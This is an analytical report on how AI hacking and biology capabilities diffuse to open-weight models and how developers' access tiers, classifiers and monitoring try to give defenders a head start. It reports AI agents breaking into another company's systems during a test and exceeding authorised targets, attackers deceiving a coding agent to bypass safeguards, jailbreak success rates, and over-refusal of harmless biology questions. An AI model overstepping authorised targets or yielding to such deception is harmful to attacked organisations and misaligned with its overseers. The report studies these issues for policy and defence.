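Cheaper computing and better training methods make an AI ability easier to copy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that AI chips doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years. Better methods halved the computing needed for one standard image-recognition task every nine months. Training a model for that task cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

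Developers can also train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The weaker model then imitates results that were expensive to discover. Developers who are behind can also let their models learn through practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai let its model GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments.

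Releasing a model's weights then gives everyone else the ability too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* estimated that a fixed sum buys nearly four times as much effective computing each year. At that rate, a developer who can spend half of what a frontier model cost could match it after about six months, while one who can spend a hundredth would need more than three years. Most people who download an open-weight model could not have afforded to train it, so its release can shorten their wait from years to months.

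### More access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, so the largest developers reach new abilities first. In symbols:

performance = f(investment), where f rises over time

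If a dangerous ability appears only above some level of performance, the largest developer gets it first, followed by medium-sized companies and eventually individuals. By then, the largest developer may have another dangerous ability that nobody else has. It therefore keeps its advantage even as each ability spreads, unless performance on the task has a ceiling.

This simple model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that better methods reach everyone, and that people can use only AI models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. Publishing or stealing an AI model's weights can immediately end the lead that model provides.

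Pilz and colleagues also note an exception to the rule that dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. A small specialised model like this could have a dangerous ability before any large developer's model does.

### Old abilities get cheaper, new ones dearer

Using a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, although the programming estimate rests on only 21 data points. They attributed roughly a threefold annual fall to better methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If this continues, work that costs $100 today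 will cost $1 to $4 in two years.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, estimates a faster fall in price, of about 13-fold a year. Some abilities got cheaper much faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall.

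But the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Open-weight models usually offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models made the fewest errors. An attacker with little money can therefore soon afford the capabilities that the best models had a year earlier, but may still fall further behind the current best models.

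### The measured lag

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of about three months for open-weight models in October 2025. By May 2026, the average for the year so far was four months. CAISI found a longer lag for one leading model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Most estimates of the lag in computer security are somewhat longer than Epoch AI's general estimates. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind the institute's estimate of four to seven months. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On The Last Ones, a simulated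 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the evidence from such simulations weaker because it has few of them.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of security tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched a model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences.

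| Estimate by | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Security | 5.7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Security | 6–7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Long simulated attacks | 4–5 |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag in security has probably shortened. In December, AISI judged that the lag had broadly held steady since then.

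A lead of a few months can still mean a large gap in results. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent in the British and American assessment in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) identifies the test as ExploitBench and says the previous best open-weight model scored 24 per cent.

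Each month of lag also matters more when the frontier moves faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means frontier models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of eight months, which gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.4 for a lag of six to ten months. The lead in task length may therefore not have shrunk, even though the lag has. This comparison is rough because the lags and doubling times come from different sets of tasks.

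Abilities also tend to be cheaper to use by the time they reach open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another such comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

An attacker may gain an open-weight model's abilities before or after its release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between comparable releases, the time a particular person needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time it takes to turn that substitute into a working attack or defence. Restricting a model could delay a defender more than an attacker if, for example, a spy agency stole access within weeks while a small company waited months for lawful access.

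### Did Mythos-level models arrive on time?

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. Another developer had already reached a similar level. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's April results, in which a second closed model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview.

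GLM-5.3 was the first serious candidate among models that anyone can download. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By that account, they arrived two or three months earlier than forecast.

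A test by Epoch AI supports the claim about exploits. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from published patches, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself.

However, GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in every ability. Barry judges it equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more likely to match Mythos Preview, because AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which came later. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, around the start of the forecast period. The forecast was therefore about right or slightly too slow, depending on which abilities count.

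The frontier had advanced by then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, and the two Astra models had already solved Zero Energy. Pilz and colleagues described this combination of access and performance effects.

Safeguards don't spread along with the abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a rival's product with its own, but other testers had found similar problems with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that it refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Even strong refusals wouldn't last long, because anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

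### Harms that need an ability and harms that need a lead

Some harms require only a fixed level of ability. Once a model can write convincing scam messages in any language, a scammer doesn't need a better one, and victims' defences don't automatically improve when more capable models are developed. These harms tend to grow as the ability spreads, because more people can cause them at lower cost.

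Other harms depend on the attacker being ahead of the defender. A zero-day is valuable to an attacker because the defender hasn't found it yet. If defenders have an equally good model and act on what it finds, they can remove many of the flaws attackers would have used. This kind of harm may be worst just after a new ability appears, then decline even as attackers' models keep improving.

Whether an attacker needs a lead over defenders depends on the target, even when the ability used is the same. Breaking into a well-maintained browser requires a lead over the people who maintain it. But a machine that nobody updates doesn't get harder to break into, so a model that can break into it today will still be able to next year.

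*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra investment tends to favour attackers when both sides invest little, but favours defenders when both invest a lot. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches thoroughly enough can find them all.

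For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other side. The defender repairs everything it finds before the attack. Then:

chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (x) | Attacker finds a flaw the defender missed | Attacker finds a flaw if the defender repairs nothing |
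|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 2% | over 99.9% |

Better models help the attacker at first, and they help the defender later only if it repairs the flaws it finds. Nobody knows which row of the table best describes today's software. The table understates the defender's prospects in that two sides with similar models will often find the same flaws, and the defender can remove those first. But real programs keep changing, and each update can introduce new flaws, which makes the defender's task harder than the table suggests.

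### The case for a head start

If defenders get a better model before attackers do, they can fix flaws that ordinary models will later be able to find. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Anthropic made the same argument for Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview.

For a given flaw, the head start is long enough if:

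time to find + time to repair + time to install < lag

Suppose the lag is five months. Defenders take one month to find a flaw, the software's maintainers take two to repair it and users take one to install the repair. Everyone is then safe a month before an ordinary model could find the flaw. If some users take six months to install the repair, they remain exposed for four months after the ordinary model arrives. Attackers may find the flaw even earlier by studying the published repair.

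*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that restrictions delay particular exploits in particular products, but do much less to delay the general ability to build exploits. This is a good objection to relying on restrictions in the long run, but a weaker one to using them to give defenders a head start, because defenders would use that time to repair particular flaws in particular products. The paper also points out that governments and organised criminals can build good scaffolds around weaker models, so restrictions may delay them less than a comparison of models suggests.

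An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. According to the article, the alliance believes nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people, so organisations have to prepare for attackers who have them. The article supports this view by citing how useful open-weight models have become for attacks. If so, the time to prepare for the abilities of early 2026 has largely run out, though a head start could still help defenders prepare for newer ones.

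### From flaws found to repairs installed

Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maintainers repair it and users install the repair. The repair rate in April was under 1 per cent, partly because the findings were so new, but it shows how far repairs can fall behind discoveries.

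If maintainers could repair 500 flaws a month (an invented rate), they would need 20 months to repair 10,000, about three to five times the lag AISI measured in July. They could reduce the danger much faster by repairing the most serious flaws first, but attackers can choose any flaw that is still open.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats the speed of repairing bugs as a bigger problem for defenders than the speed of finding them. It recommends comparing models by the cost of the whole process at a fixed standard of quality. Open-weight models can lower that cost for defenders by drafting repairs, writing tests or checking private code that a company can't send to an outside provider. Their spread therefore helps some defenders as well as attackers.

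Once developers write a repair, they still have to get it to users. The repairs in Epoch AI's Firefox test were already public, but the updates containing them hadn't yet gone out. During that interval, even people who install every update immediately are exposed, and Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This controlled test doesn't show that criminals have done the same. But a criminal group could easily afford $1,000, so developers now have a strong reason to shorten the time between publishing a repair and shipping it.

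### Organisations that update late

Users then have to install the update. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

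Murphy and Stone call organisations that lag behind in this way "trailing-edge". They often have old software and too few security staff, and tend to spend more on security only after an attack. Murphy and Stone suggest this may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, many steps in an attack needed a person, and attackers risked arrest, so most vulnerable organisations were never worth attacking.

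AI changes that calculation by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2 per cent chance of earning $100,000, so its expected return is $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour, a criminal who cares only about money won't try. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the firm's defences are no worse.

An attacker doesn't need a frontier model for this, only one that is good enough and cheap. Falling prices could therefore increase the danger to these firms even if the best defenders stay ahead. Murphy and Stone add that attackers will build exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. This leaves firms less time to install updates, so catching up with today's best practice may not be enough.

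Several things could limit the harm. Large technology companies also protect their customers, including small firms that keep their files on services those companies secure. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged attacks by the models of early 2026 to be generally noisy and fairly easy to detect. That helps only organisations that monitor their systems for attacks, and Murphy and Stone report that many don't use standard intrusion-detection software.

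The argument, made in 2025, was largely a prediction. The break-ins that Anthropic described in September 2026 fit it fairly well, since they mostly relied on stolen passwords and outdated software, but they don't show how much of the damage came from AI making attacks cheaper.

### When AI attacks AI

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI is better at attack or defence. They ran 23 contests, each between two teams with identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

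| Result | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defender did so and kept services running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers on the loosest definition of success, but that advantage disappeared once they had to keep the machine's services running. This matters because a hospital can't protect its records by making them unavailable to doctors. On the strictest definition, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as defenders, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

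The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of parity, because with only 46 teams a real advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected. Repairing one flaw may also be easier or harder than getting into a machine for reasons unrelated to attack and defence. In 12 of the 23 contests neither side won, most often because neither attacker captured anything.

The contests are useful evidence against the idea that equally capable AI always favours attackers. They provide little evidence about the effect of a head start, because both sides had the same model and started at the same time. A more informative test would give the defender a frontier model some weeks before an attacker arrived with an ordinary one, and then reverse the roles. It would also use current models, since Sonnet 4 is far behind them.

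### Why biology is different

A maintainer can write a software fix in days and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine or drug takes longer because it has to pass human trials, and then factories have to make enough of it and health services have to deliver it. The first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. If a dangerous biological ability reached ordinary models in four to seven months, a countermeasure that took eleven months would arrive after those models already had the ability.

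AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. According to The Next Web, SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks. But SaferAI compared scores, and the laboratory trials showed that a high score on a biology test doesn't mean a novice could carry out the work.

A better model may also give the defender less of an advantage. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, and that governments should act early on such abilities. More of the harm would then depend on a fixed level of ability, because human bodies can't be patched as software can when models improve.

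Biological attacks also take time to prepare, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and repeated experiments. Defenders can use that time, but they usually don't know which agent to prepare for. A software team, by contrast, can search its own program for the flaws an attacker would use. A head start in biology would therefore be most useful for measures that work against many threats, such as better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks, and stocks of protective equipment.

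## How are access tiers built around these gains, and do they work?

To give defenders a head start, someone has to decide who counts as a defender and give those people a model that others can't use. Developers do this with access tiers, levels of permission that set which of a model's capabilities each user can use. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their best models to the public with the most dangerous abilities restricted, and offer those abilities to vetted customers. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, as Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

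### What a developer has to decide

A developer can restrict access to a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or only to some of its abilities. Restricting only some abilities takes much less away from the public, since an accountant loses nothing if a model won't write exploits. But the developer then needs a reliable way to tell which requests are dangerous.

The developer also has to choose who qualifies. If only the maintainers of widely used software qualify, few criminals will get access, but most honest security workers won't get it either. Each group the developer adds gives more defenders access, but also gives attackers more ways to get it.

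Identity is easier to check than purpose. An AI company can ask for a passport or a business registration, but a request to find a flaw looks the same whoever makes it. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers had told the model they were doing defensive security testing. A tier that relied on users' descriptions of their work would therefore be easy to enter. Checking the customer's employer is better, though an employee of an honest company could still misuse the access.

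Monitoring can catch people whom vetting misses, but the developer may have to keep customers' conversations, which a bank or hospital may not accept. When the developer won't let the model answer a request, it can refuse outright, pass the request to a weaker model, or pause the work until a person has looked at it.

### Anthropic: one model, two names

Anthropic introduced its current access tiers in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but only vetted partners could use Mythos, which had some safeguards removed.

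When someone sent Fable a request, separate AI systems called classifiers checked it for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If they found any of these, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. The user therefore lost only Fable's marginal capability gain over Opus 4.8. The classifiers checked for distillation because a competitor could train a model on Fable's answers and release it with nearly the same capabilities but without the safeguards.

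The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model under two names. Anthropic says safeguards "block or limit" Fable's performance in risky areas. Vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program for security teams or the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers.

Anthropic's cyber programme has had three tiers since 6 October. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members will move to the Specialized tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Every tier includes the company's most capable models, so the tiers presumably differ in how much the classifiers still block.

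The programme also covers publicly available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the public versions of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 block most cyber work, and that approved customers can have some of these blocks removed. Restricting these models makes sense because Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both cyber tests for which Anthropic published the two models' results. If Anthropic had restricted only the Mythos models, anyone could have used the higher-scoring model for cyberattacks.

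Anthropic keeps all conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default to spot attacks spread over many requests. It says it doesn't train new models on them. For customers who can't allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, it is preparing a system that monitors conversations stored on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already had a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. As a result, some of the users with the fewest restrictions may also be those whose conversations Anthropic stores for the least time.

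### OpenAI: Daybreak

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and uses separate filters to block others. Daybreak, its access programme for security work, has one tier for each of these protections. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general models and suits most defenders, who need to find flaws, review code, investigate break-ins and check fixes. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, which refuse far fewer requests.

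The table shows how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as building exploits, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

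Blue made almost no difference in this test because the model itself still refused requests. Blue may help a lot with everyday defensive work, which the test left out. The 57.3 per cent figure means that OpenAI vetted people for advanced research and then gave them a model that refused more than four in ten advanced requests.

Applicants have to prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept limits on how they use the models. OpenAI also monitors their work. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, which helps protect their accounts if their passwords are stolen.

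OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, after rating it Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue was due to follow. Riley reports that in November OpenAI was extending this early access to more organisations and to individual researchers. OpenAI had also trained a version called GPT-6 Cyber, which went first to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, they could reach it only from approved networks. The remaining Daybreak Red customers were due to get it within weeks.

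GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month. OpenAI again rated it Critical in cybersecurity and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Training a separate model for the top tier takes more work than switching off a filter, but it lets the developer teach the model to stay within its authorised targets, which vetting customers can't ensure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a task in a test environment. An honest customer's agent could do the same. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what its user has authorised, and tested it on hard tasks surrounded by easy targets that were off limits. Without any safety instructions, it went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for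 GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Access for biologists

In June, Anthropic sent most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. It planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. Separate permissions limit the damage if the company approves the wrong person, because a dishonest biologist doesn't also get help with hacking.

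Daybreak covers only security work. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. OpenAI's public models have refused fewer biology questions than Anthropic's, so biologists using them have needed special permission less often.

The best public evidence on this comes from a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists write 542 questions at three levels of risk:

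- 249 questions on the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for general users
- 149 on research that has legitimate uses but could be misused, which models should answer only for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, which models should answer for everybody

Each of 52 models received every question ten times. Refusal rates on the hazardous questions (the first two groups) ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every open-weight model refused less than half of them. Most models answered over 98 per cent of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent.

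Anthropic's protections were strongest on its more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused only 41.1 per cent of the hazardous questions. This pattern fits a policy of restricting only the help that people couldn't get elsewhere.

Marshall and colleagues later retested four of the models on the same questions, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests since October.

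| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |
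| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | 97–99% throughout |

Developers can change the filters around a model at any time, so a safety report published at release can be out of date within weeks. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 also suggest that some filters were poorly targeted. Gemini refused far more hazardous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Within a week, Opus was answering many more harmless questions while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.

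Many of the test's harmless biology questions are deliberately close to harmful ones, so Opus 5.5's 56.7 per cent answer rate doesn't mean it refuses almost half of ordinary biology questions. The test counts any substantive response as an answer, whether or not it is correct or useful, and asks each question directly, without any attempt to trick the model.

Someone whom Anthropic's models refuse can still get some kind of answer from another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and six models together answered 388. The refusals therefore withhold only a better answer. How much that matters depends on how far the frontier model leads in biology, and the evidence on that is weak.

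### How well the barriers hold

A jailbreak is a request worded or arranged to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

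That would still leave a persistent attacker a good chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. With Sol, the figure would be over 99 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same trick may work every time or never. But refusals work much better if the developer also notices the failed attempts. OpenAI combines refusals with monitoring by having Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

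This progress can also reverse. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well in testing, and OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz says this adjustment only partly made up for the weaker resistance.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, so its classifiers are mainly meant to make them so slow and costly that monitoring can catch the user before much harm is done.

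False alarms are the main drawback for honest users. Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and almost all of those users were probably harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are malicious, and that the classifiers flag 40,000, including all 100. Then 399 of every 400 flagged sessions belong to people who meant no harm. Being switched to Opus 4.8 is a minor inconvenience for most of them, but a serious problem for a security researcher who needed the better model and may trigger the classifiers in nearly every session.

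OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work that has no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs. If the system that monitors for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

There is less evidence about people getting into a restricted tier. The criminal mentioned earlier failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reported almost no misuse of Fable or Mythos in September. But an intruder who used an approved customer's account carefully would be hard to tell apart from the customer.

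### The government steps in

The companies designed these tiers, but in June 2026 the US government showed it could overrule them. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a process for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials were still working out the process.

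On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that the department acted because a way round the safeguards had exposed the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

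Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic restored the model to a small group of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name them, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

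The government let Mythos, the less restricted model, return first. There was some logic to this, because only vetted organisations had access to Mythos, while a way past Fable's classifiers could in principle have given anyone the same abilities.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's order had a factual basis. The government had published no criteria that anyone could use to check its decision.

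Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chips and model weights, which someone has to ship or copy. An online service can disappear in a day, and customers who had built it into their work usually had no contractual remedy.

### Who is left out

Many defenders complain that tiers keep out the people they are supposed to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes security start-ups and allied governments finding only a few American corporations on Anthropic's first list of partners.

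The companies have responded by widening access. Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 participants and added about 150 organisations in June. The newcomers included power, water and healthcare companies, and reportedly NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to provide free use for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

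Small organisations can also benefit without applying for access themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare may build OpenAI's cyber models into products for their clients. This is probably the most useful route for the trailing-edge organisations discussed earlier. A clinic with no security staff wouldn't know how to use Mythos, but it may already pay somebody to protect its network, and that provider could use products built on these models.

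Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) says that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. A week earlier, Anthropic had put the number at over 10,000 flaws in important software, so the figures probably count different things. Both are impressive, but neither measures how many flaws a wider release would have uncovered, or how many of those flaws attackers would have found first.

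Timing is a bigger weakness in the companies' answer. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, a defender who waits six months for approval loses most or all of the head start on that model. Faster approval would help, and so would letting defenders apply once and then get each new model automatically, as Anthropic's programme now seems to allow.

Wider access also makes it more likely that a criminal will steal a login. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of having one stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The developer can cancel a stolen login once it notices the theft, so this risk is a stronger argument for good monitoring and hardware keys than for keeping the programme small.

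**Foreign users** complain that they can lose access through no fault of their own. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Leicht had predicted in May that the American government would use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. He suggests that allies offer cheap energy and sites for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access. An American company that broke such a guarantee would risk losing its investment.

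*Sovereign by necessity?* also recommends negotiated guarantees, with open-weight models as a fallback. Nobody can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded, but its cyber abilities will usually be some months behind the frontier. China, where the best open-weight models come from, could also stop its companies from publishing new ones.

The charge of favouritism towards large firms is partly fair. Leicht expects that only start-ups rich enough to hire lawyers and lobbyists will get on the approved lists. Starting with large firms makes sense when they maintain widely used software, since one approval for the maker of a popular browser can protect hundreds of millions of people. But that doesn't explain why a large security company should get a better model than a small rival that sells the same service. Leicht points out that some rationing would happen even without tiers,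 because every additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing power.

Developers are also awkwardly placed to judge their own customers. They earn money from each customer they approve, but a scandal may hurt them more than a hundred unfair rejections that nobody hears about. They do know their own models best, and handing the decision to government doesn't by itself make it fairer, as the administration's handling of access in June showed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described its way of choosing who got access as "No law. No process. No oversight."

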